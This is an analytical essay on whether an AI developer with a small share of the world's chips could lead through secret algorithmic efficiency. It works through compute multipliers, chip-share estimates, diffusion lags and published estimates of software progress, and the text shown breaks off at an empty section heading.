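# Secret algorithmic efficiency as a substitute for chips in an AI lead

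## Could secret efficiency make up for a small share of the world's chips?

AI developers compete for chips, since more chips let them train larger models, test more ideas and serve more customers. They also compete over methods, because a better method gets the same result from fewer chips, and in recent years the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing theirs. So a developer with a modest share of the world's chips could in principle be far ahead of everyone else, if its methods were good enough and nobody else had them. Arithmetic can partly determine how good the methods would have to be and how long the developer would have to keep them secret.

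### Compute and compute multipliers

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. In training, a developer runs the model on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which researchers call compute and count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

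Much of the industry's appetite for compute goes back to scaling laws. Researchers found these regularities by training many models of different sizes. As training compute goes up, a model's loss (its average prediction error) goes down along a smooth curve, which for language models is close to

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. Because α is small, reducing the error takes large increases in compute. If α were 0.1, halving the part of the error above E would take about a thousand times the compute. People in the field therefore talk about ten or a hundred times more compute, and seldom about a few more chips.

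A better method moves the whole curve. James Betker, a machine-learning engineer, explained how in a blog post, *Compute Multipliers* (2023). A method that reaches a given loss with half as much compute as the old one has a compute multiplier of 2. A developer's effective compute is its physical compute times its multiplier, or the amount that someone using the old method would need for the same result. In the scaling law, effective compute replaces C. A multiplier is meaningful only relative to a baseline, since a multiplier of 10 over the methods of 2020 could be a multiplier of 1 over what everybody uses today.

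Betker gives the example of a discovery that raises efficiency by 20%, which is roughly like adding 20% more chips to the developer's training fleet. In practice the discovery is worth slightly more than the extra chips, because chips in a larger cluster spend more time waiting for one another. A cluster with 20% more chips might be only 18% faster. Even a 5% gain saves about $5 million for a company with 4,000 chips at $25,000 each. But by definition, a discovery counts as a compute multiplier only if it helps at every model size, and many ideas that look good in small tests don't.

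In 2022 Google's DeepMind published a well-known multiplier in the Chinchilla paper, which showed how much data a developer should use for a given amount of training compute. OpenAI had recommended far too little data in a 2020 paper. Anyone who switched to the new recipe got a better model from the same chips. Software progress is the fall over time in the compute that a given ability requires, as many such changes in algorithms, data and training recipes accumulate.

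### Why secrets might count for more than chips

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs "will matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster". By his estimate, efficiency had been improving by about threefold a year, with further gains from changes that make a model more useful without more training. If that continued until developers built AI as capable as people across the board, efficiency would improve by several more orders of magnitude. Until a couple of years earlier, he argued, researchers had published nearly everything, so anyone with enough money could build a fairly good model. Now the leading laboratories had stopped sharing their methods, and almost all of the important progress was happening inside them. He expected those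 methods to diverge and a few American companies to end up with an edge of 10x, 100x or more, provided that they did not leak their secrets.

He was writing about the United States and China, mostly to complain about security. He estimated that American export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, while American laboratories let algorithmic secrets worth a threefold gain leak "all over the place". But the same reasoning applies to a single company. Buying chips adds to a developer's fleet, while a better method multiplies what the whole fleet can do, including the chips bought next year. The gains from two methods that work independently also multiply each other. A method needs no factory or power station, and although rivals can outbid the developer for chips, they can't buy a method they don't know about.

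Perhaps the strongest part of the case is Aschenbrenner's argument about data. He thought that developers who simply enlarged the models of 2024 would run short of data, after which more compute would not produce a better model. A developer who found a way past that point, through reinforcement learning, synthetic data or something else, would have more than a multiplier on its compute, because rivals without the method could not make up for it with any number of chips.

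Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seems to hold a related view. Betker heard him use the phrase "compute multipliers" in two podcast interviews in 2023, both times while talking about information security, and took him to rank the proprietary ones among Anthropic's most valuable secrets. This is good evidence that a leading developer thinks it has secrets worth guarding, but weak evidence about how large the gains are. The multipliers in Betker's examples are 5% and 20%. Even at 20% each, it would take thirteen independent gains, multiplied together, to exceed 10x, and rivals would have to lack all thirteen for the whole amount to count as an advantage.

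Aschenbrenner's figures are forecasts, and they depend on the secrets not leaking. He did not think they would stay secret under the security of the time, when thousands of people had access to the important ones. But he thought companies could protect them, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, and quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

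### How small the shares are

A leading developer has only a modest share of the world's chips, at least for now. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%, and the five American developers with the most compute probably had less than half. The rest went to other developers of language models, to models for images, biology or robotics, and to the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

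In September 2026, Epoch AI published newer estimates for the same date in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They are measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The September estimates don't include shares of the world total, but dividing them by the May estimate of that total gives rough shares. The May estimate was 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, and 12 million if they take six.

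| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Approximate share of working world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4–5% |

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the OpenAI figure starts from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and a separate calculation from its cloud bills gives almost the same result. The Anthropic figure relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI had to guess Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips, and put it between a third and two thirds.

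Owning chips is also different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but rents out much of it and runs its own products on much of the rest. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

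The shares have probably risen since. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have more than 5 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, up from about 2 and somewhat less than 2 at the start of the year. He also expected them together to take about 30% of all the compute that the world adds in 2026. His spoken figures aren't quite consistent. He expected the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, and 30% of that is 9 gigawatts, but growth from about 2 to just over 5 at each company adds up to 6 or 7.

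Still, they allow a rough update. Jason Li of Epoch AI found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so new chips now make up about 60% of the total. If the two companies took 30% of the new chips, their joint share rose from about a fifth to just over a quarter, or perhaps 12% to 15% for each company. One eighth (12.5%) is therefore a fair round estimate of a leading developer's share in late 2026.

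A leading developer's share of the world's chips may not stay small for long. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold. Dylan Patel expects the two companies to take 40% to 50% of new compute in 2027 and to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, if regulation does not slow them down. In that case, a leading developer would no longer have a small share for secret methods to make up for.

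All of these percentages are based on H100-equivalents, which measure only theoretical peak arithmetic speed. Inference speed also depends on memory and on the links between chips, so two developers with the same number of H100-equivalents can have quite different capacity to serve users. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that its raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

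### Gains that everyone shares

Most software progress gives nobody an advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models an AI system's performance as a function of its developer's spending on training compute. When efficiency improves, whether through cheaper chips or better algorithms, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the "access effect"). A given budget also buys more performance, for the largest developer as much as for the smallest (the "performance effect").

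They illustrate this with three developers: one with a very large budget, one with a moderate budget and one private individual. At first none of them can build a model with some ability X. As efficiency improves, the richest developer gets there first, then the second, then the individual. By then the richest has moved on to abilities that the other two cannot reach. The developers remain in the same order, with the same ratios between their budgets, even though the gap would seem to be closing to someone who looked only at ability X.

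The same conclusion follows from the scaling law. If a new method multiplies everyone's effective compute by 10, the ratio between any two developers' effective compute doesn't change. The gap between their losses narrows a little, because both have moved to a flatter part of the curve. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about tasks with a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and on a task like that, better methods help followers catch up because the leader has little room to improve.

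All of this assumes that every developer has equal access to the improvements, an assumption that Pilz and colleagues state and later drop. It was already doubtful by 2023. OpenAI had described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but four years later it published almost none of these details for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues concluded that new methods were accumulating at the leading developers and spreading only through leaks, independent discovery and people changing jobs.

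But they expected this to help the developers that already had the most compute, since those can pay for large teams and attract the best researchers. Secret efficiency can substitute for chips only if the developer with fewer chips has the better secrets. Their model doesn't rule this out, but it is an extra condition, and easy to overlook when comparing one developer with "the world".

### How large an advantage, and how long a lead

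A developer's private advantage, m, is the part of its efficiency that rivals lack. It equals the developer's compute multiplier divided by a rival's on the same date. If both have a multiplier of 50 over the methods of 2020, m is 1. The calculations below use round numbers for illustration and don't measure any real company's advantage.

Suppose that a developer has a fraction s of the world's chips and that everyone else, with the remaining 1 − s, uses the same less efficient methods. Each of the developer's chips does the work of m ordinary ones. Its share of the world's effective compute is then

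sm / (sm + 1 − s)

With s at 12.5%, a private advantage of 3 gives the developer an effective share of 30%. An advantage of 7 gives 50%, equal to the rest of the world combined. An advantage of 100, the top of Aschenbrenner's range, gives about 93%.

The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. A share of 12.5% means the developer has one chip for every seven held by everyone else, and the private advantage multiplies the developer's side of that ratio. A sevenfold advantage makes the odds even, while reaching nine to one, an effective share of 90%, takes a 63-fold advantage. The required advantage also depends on the starting share. A developer with 10% of the chips needs a ninefold advantage to reach an effective share of half, and one with 20% needs only a fourfold advantage.

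The size of the advantage is connected to time. Call the period between one developer's first use of a method and a rival's effective use of it the diffusion lag. If software improves by a factor of g every year and rivals are always L years behind, they are using the methods that the developer had L years ago, and so

m = g^L

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a sevenfold advantage requires a lag of about 21 months. At tenfold a year, it requires about 10 months. The table shows the results for some other lags, again with 12.5% of the chips.

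| Diffusion lag | Private advantage at 3x a year | Effective share | Private advantage at 10x a year | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 16% | 1.8 | 20% |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 20% | 3.2 | 31% |
| 12 months | 3 | 30% | 10 | 59% |
| 24 months | 9 | 56% | 100 | 93% |

At the slower rate, a lead of a few months does little. Even six months of complete secrecy raises the developer's share of the world's compute only from an eighth to a fifth. At the faster rate, a year's lead is enough for a majority. The outcome depends heavily on how fast software improves and how long methods stay private, and people have tried to measure both.

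By the same formula, at Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a 10x advantage is two years of progress and a 100x advantage is four. This is consistent with his expectation that American laboratories would be "years ahead" by default. But anyone who accepts the 100x at that rate must also accept that rivals will take four years to find or steal what the leader knows, which is inconsistent with a lead of six months.

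### What the sums assume

The formulas use one rate of progress and one multiplier for everything a developer does, but real methods are more uneven. Some help only training or only inference. Others are scale-dependent, meaning the gain changes with the amount of training compute, so a developer with a small training run may see little of it. Aschenbrenner's method for getting past a shortage of data does not fit the formulas, because no finite m describes something that rivals cannot do with any amount of compute.

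The formula also simplifies copying by assuming that rivals get nothing until the lag is over and then get everything. In reality they hear rumours, hire people and work some things out on their own, and they may also train on the leader's published outputs. If software improves threefold a year, the lag is 21 months, and rivals have independently found half of that period's progress, measured on a log scale, the leader's private advantage falls from about 7 times to the square root of that, about 2.6 times. Its effective share is then 27% instead of 50%. The formula could also understate the advantage, because a rival may know that a method exists and still need months to get it working on different chips.

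The assumption most favourable to the argument is that rivals have no secrets of their own. They almost certainly do, since all of the large American developers employ strong researchers and publish little. If each developer has its own multiplier M, the effective share of developer A is its chips times its multiplier, divided by the sum of the same product over everyone:

s_A M_A / (s_1 M_1 + s_2 M_2 + …)

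Suppose developer A's secrets are worth 7x over the public methods, and its rivals have different secrets worth 2x on average, weighted by their chips. A's private advantage is then 7/2, or 3.5, and its effective share is a third.

The efficiency advantage a leader needs is smaller if it is compared only with its competitors rather than with the rest of the world. More than half of all AI compute was probably not being used by the five developers in the first table, and much of it was busy with things like ranking Instagram posts. OpenAI had about 28% of those five developers' combined compute at the end of 2025, so a private 2.5-fold efficiency advantage would have given it half of their effective compute. Nobody is currently using the other chips to compete with the leader, but their owners can rent them to a rival, as SpaceX has already done with a large part of its own by renting to Anthropic.

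People who talk about a lead usually mean a lead over the nearest rival, which requires a much smaller efficiency advantage. The ratio of two developers' effective compute is the ratio of their chips multiplied by the private advantage. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute in December 2025. An advantage of just under 1.5 would have made up the difference, which corresponds to a lag of about four months if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. SpaceXAI had a little over a third of OpenAI's compute and would have needed an advantage of 2.8, or a lag of 11 months. A developer can therefore overtake its largest rival through secrets that would barely change its share of the world total. A developer with a threefold advantage could have three times the effective compute of an equally large rival while the world as a whole still had more than twice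 as much as that developer.

Dylan Patel estimates that most of the leading Chinese laboratories, except ByteDance, have 100 to 200 megawatts of compute, and he expects Anthropic to have more than 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. The ratio is at least 25 to 1, and worse if the Chinese laboratories also have poorer chips. Yet he says their models are not that far behind, relative to the compute they have. If secret efficiency were the explanation, then by the same calculation, with threefold progress a year, their methods would have to be about three years ahead of Anthropic's, which is hard to believe.

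A developer's total compute is a poor measure of how much it uses to train any one model. Dylan Patel says the main training run for Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. He estimates that a laboratory uses about half of its compute for research, much of it experiments on new ideas, and another 40% for inference. If those figures are right, the gap in compute for the final training run is far narrower than the gap in total compute, and a much smaller secret efficiency advantage could close it. But the gap in compute for the experiments that produce new methods would remain wide.

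## How fast has the compute needed for a given ability fallen?

Researchers have estimated the pace of software progress in two main ways, and their central estimates range from about 1.6x to 60x a year. Some of the spread is noise, but much of it arises because researchers use the same name for different quantities.

### Two ways of measuring

The simpler way to measure this is to pick a test score and track how much training compute a model needs to reach it each year. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet set a record in recognising objects in photographs. In 2020 two OpenAI researchers, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, retrained newer open-source networks and found that they could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7x a year.

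The estimated rate depends on which score is chosen as the target. If the target is easy, an old model could have reached it with somewhat more compute, so better methods seem unimportant. If the target is hard enough, the old model might never reach it, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to better methods. According to *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a later analysis of this approach, the choice of target can change the estimated rate by a factor of about ten.

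The other way is to fit an equation that links a model's performance to its training compute and its release date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a given proportional increase in compute adds to the score, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama, each with four models that shared a training recipe and so differed in little besides compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Raising the score by the same amount with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a fixed score was falling about sixfold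 a year.

The whole result therefore depends on twelve Llama models. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives an estimate of 4x a year, and using k from Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1x and 50x.

### The eight-month estimate

The figure most people quote comes from an older paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). In it, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the statistical method to language models from 2012 to 2023. They collected results for more than 400 models, 25 of which they tested themselves. For 231 of the models, they knew the publication date, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data and the loss on a standard collection of text.

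They began with a scaling law that separates the size of a model, N, from the size of its dataset, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data in words, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then let the effective values of N and D grow each year, to represent algorithms that use each parameter and each word more efficiently. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective N and effective D. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each one predicted the loss of models left out of the fit.

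Ho and colleagues' preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3, which they rounded to 8 months and about 5 to 14. At the rounded figures, the compute needed for a given loss fell 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study. But in the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Ho and colleagues kept the 8 months and widened the interval to between 2 and 22 months, or 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

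If their original rate held from 2014 to 2023, efficiency improved about 22,000x, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. They were wary of this figure because nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000x. They isolated the effect of one innovation, the Transformer, the 2017 neural network design that nearly all language models now use. It improved efficiency about 7x, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

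The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress has come from post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools.

### Later estimates

In 2025 Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about 4x a year. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, often of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. In the same passage, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Amodei starts from his team's 2020 figure of 1.68x a year, apparently the AlexNet result, and says that it left out "efficiency and hardware". So his 4x may include the benefit of better chips, which rivals can buy too.

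MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The author, Aaron Scher, applied the fixed-score method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16x fall in compute per year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60x. Scher's overall guess was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

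The estimate measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after someone first achieves it. This may differ from how quickly better methods improve the best models, because followers know the ability is possible and can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in a February 2026 newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The estimate includes gains from post-training. It is Ho's personal guess rather than a measurement or an official Epoch AI figure.

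Newer estimates haven't converged on a higher number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. That average gives most weight to the compute needed to run models, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures in this section. Tadepalli also found that estimates in existing sources differ by an order of magnitude.

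The last column below applies the formula m = g^L to each rate and gives the lag that a sevenfold private advantage would require.

| Estimate | Rate per year | Stated range | Lag needed for a 7x advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8x | 1.8x–5.3x, later 1.5x–64x | 22 months |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4x | none | 17 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1x–50x | 13 months |
| MIRI, 2025, overall guess | 20x | 2x–200x | 8 months |
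| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x | 10 months |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x | 25 months |

### Why the rates could be wrong

Critics of the catch-up estimate said that it was largely due to two models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Many people believe that both used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and measuring from an inefficient model exaggerates later progress. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from about 60x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic who had raised the point withdrew it, but still thought that two models shouldn't change the average so much.

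The fixed-score method can produce absurd results. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Taken as a trend, that is a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. A more natural reading is that the two developers had different techniques at the same time, and this measure counts the difference between them as progress over time.

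A related problem is that the 2024 equation makes efficiency depend only on the date, as though every developer had equally good methods in a given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill argues that this can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction, because developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes to data results that came from the methods, and the estimated rate is too low. If good methods instead lead developers to use less data, the estimated rate is too high.

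It's hard to know which of these happens more. In experiments that hold methods fixed, the exponent β on data is about 0.37, while the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. Since the estimated rate has β in the denominator, Whitfill tentatively concludes that the fit overstated progress by a factor of about nine. If that factor applied to the whole estimate, a halving time of 8 months would become six years, or about 12% a year. Whitfill doesn't rely on this factor, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. But Whitfill's simulations show that the error can be large in either direction. With a true rate of 45% a year, the fit gave 16.5% when good methods and large datasets tended to go together, and 93% when they tended not to.

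Both methods rely on benchmarks, and developers can train specifically for the most closely watched tests, so scores may improve faster than usefulness does. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because the models also get better at other things.

The compute figures are also incomplete. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for post-training, so estimates mostly count pre-training alone and can understate the compute behind a recent model. They also usually omit the compute used to train the teacher of a distilled model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. That apparent gain of more than thirtyfold depended on training the teacher first.

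### What the gains consist of

If efficiency improved 10x a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models look internally. Either the 10x estimate is too high or most of the gain comes from something other than better algorithms.

Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, sorts the efficiency gains by type. In the core learning algorithm, he counts the Transformer as one gain and estimates that later improvements probably totaled less than 10x from 2018 to early 2026, or around 30% a year. The largest gain he could quantify was 2x or 3x from the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model to process each word. He separately lists methods that let a model handle long documents, which he considers important but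 hard to quantify.

Byrnes also has a category for engineering that makes a particular model run well on particular chips. He sees a ceiling on these gains, since no cluster can use more than 100% of its chips' capacity, and he suspects that Amodei's 4x double-counts some of this work. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, buys more of them, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5x multiplier, although it has only returned to its earlier efficiency. Byrnes is right that this adds nothing to a long-run trend. But if a rival with the same chips stays at 40%, the company has a private 1.5x advantage, so this kind of work could matter more to a race between developers than to the history of the field.

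The rest of his breakdown consists of better data and of changes he doesn't think efficiency can describe, such as training models to reason at length. Others do quantify those changes, and Ho's review includes an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small model. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving is the product of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100x over seven years, or about 1.9x a year.

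Beren Millidge had already made a stronger case for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Millidge attributed this to data, since Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge presented this as a view from experience and suggested testing it by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

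For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest was worth a 12x increase in compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth 3.7x. Changing both together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44x, so they overlapped a good deal when measured in compute, even though the researchers found that their effects on the test score were mostly additive.

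This is the most direct evidence on the question, but 10^19 FLOP is about a millionth of the compute used to train leading models by 2024. Careful filtering probably helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for junk. But some improvements to recipes help only in large training runs, and the researchers think the main value of that work was to make large runs possible. They also left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts, on which the leading companies now spend heavily. So data probably explains a large part of the gains, perhaps most, but nobody has shown this at the scale of leading models.

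### Copying an idea and copying a dataset

Whether efficiency gains come from ideas or data matters for secrecy because the two leak in different ways. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data fits in a sentence, so a researcher who changes jobs will remember it. Nobody can memorize trillions of words or thousands of automatically graded practice tasks, so a rival has to steal the files or build its own version. If most of a leader's efficiency comes from its data, Aschenbrenner's worry about what an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation applies to a smaller part of the advantage.

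However, a rival can often buy data without knowing any secret. Millidge reports that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from the large AI laboratories. A competitor with enough money can hire the same firms and the same kinds of experts. It can also get some of the benefit of the leader's dataset by training on the leader's outputs. The money and time a rival needs to catch up are the main protection for a lead in data, and secrecy about the algorithms adds little.

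The distinction between data and ideas isn't perfectly sharp, because knowing which data to collect, how to filter it and in what order to use it is also an idea, perhaps one that can be stated briefly. A recipe for synthetic data might leak in a conversation, but the rival would still need the compute to generate the data, which would be a serious obstacle for a developer with few chips.

### Rates for the whole field

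None of these estimates measures a private advantage. The 2024 equation gives every developer the same efficiency on the same date, so it assumes that m is 1 instead of estimating it. The experiment with old and new datasets used only public material, so any developer could have had its 15x gain in efficiency. The other estimates cover only models whose training compute outsiders can work out, which excludes many of the models most likely to have been built with secret methods.

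The catch-up rate is especially easy to misuse, because part of the 60x a year comes from followers learning from the leader or training on its outputs. For a lag of just six months, the formula would give the leader a 7.7x advantage, but this counts the followers' copying as the leader's gain. If anything, a fast catch-up rate suggests that an efficiency advantage doesn't last long.

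## Does having fewer chips limit the efficiency a developer can find and use?

Having few chips could limit both which efficient methods a developer finds and how much it gains from them. Finding a method may take many large experiments. Some methods also help only in very large training runs, so a developer without enough chips for such a run gains little from them, however well it understands them. A single rate of progress for the whole field, such as 3x or 10x a year, doesn't account for either limit.

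### Gains that grow with the training run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the single compute multiplier with a function. If a new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the result of an old method trained with compute C, then f(C) is the multiplier at that scale. If f is 2 everywhere, the new method halves the compute needed by a student and by OpenAI alike. If f rises with C, a multiplier means little unless the amount of compute is also given.

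They first looked for fixed gains. In an ablation experiment on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one component at a time and measured how much the compute needed to reach the same loss changed. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44x gain, a newer activation function 1.17x, and the standard optimizer 1.67x over a plainer one. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from moving the step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a steady range. All the changes together gave less than 10x, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000x for the same period.

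The gains also overlapped. For the whole package, which included the move from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before the Transformer, multiplying the separate estimates predicted a 21.7x gain, but the measured gain was 7.9x. For the four changes that separate an early Transformer from a modern one, the predicted gain was 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare estimating each gain separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so testing car parts this way would overstate the value of each one. The amount of overlap is uncertain, because the two measured gains were 5.9x and 2.7x when they used individual training curves instead of fitted lines.

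Such overlap makes it harder for a developer to build a large private advantage out of many small secrets. Thirteen gains of 20% would give a 10x advantage if their effects multiplied fully. They would give about 5x if they overlapped as much, on a log scale, as the changes in the 7.9x package, and 1.7x if they overlapped as much as the four Transformer changes. A company that tests its secrets one at a time may well overestimate their combined value.

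The large gains came from elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. To get within 3.4 of the lowest possible loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer (the same 7.9x as before). To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted exponents on compute were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two laws equal shows that f(C) grows in proportion to

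C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so the multiplier nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute goes up tenfold. Counted by the Transformer's compute, which is what its owner actually pays for, the multiplier rises about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase. At the compute levels of 2017, they estimate a gain of about 77x.

The gain from the Chinchilla rule also depends on scale, but in a different way. OpenAI's earlier advice on how much data to use was nearly right at around 10^20 FLOP and got worse at larger scales. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the new rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 2 at 1.3 × 10^21 and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, which is their figure for the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023. This assumes that developers had been following OpenAI's advice, which is unclear for many models.

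Their reconstruction of progress up to 2023 looks like this:

| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the gains on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| OpenAI's 2020 data rule to Chinchilla | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore explain 88% of the reconstructed log gains. The other 12% may also be partly scale-dependent, since most of it comes from mixture-of-experts models, whose gain was assumed to be a fixed 2x based on earlier studies. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites two papers on the mixture-of-experts gain. One estimates it at 7x for 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20x for 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but both papers found that the gain rises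 with compute.

The 3,360x figure is rough at best because it depends on a very long extrapolation. The experiments used runs of roughly 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP, and the results in the table come from extending the fitted lines about five orders of magnitude further. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curve pinned to the measured result at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers also know little about how best to train a large LSTM, so a well-tuned one might do better than the line predicts. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, because the growth is visible within the measured range, and the two changes still accounted for most of the gains in all of these tests. But the study stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training and better data.

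### Why the pattern matters for a lead

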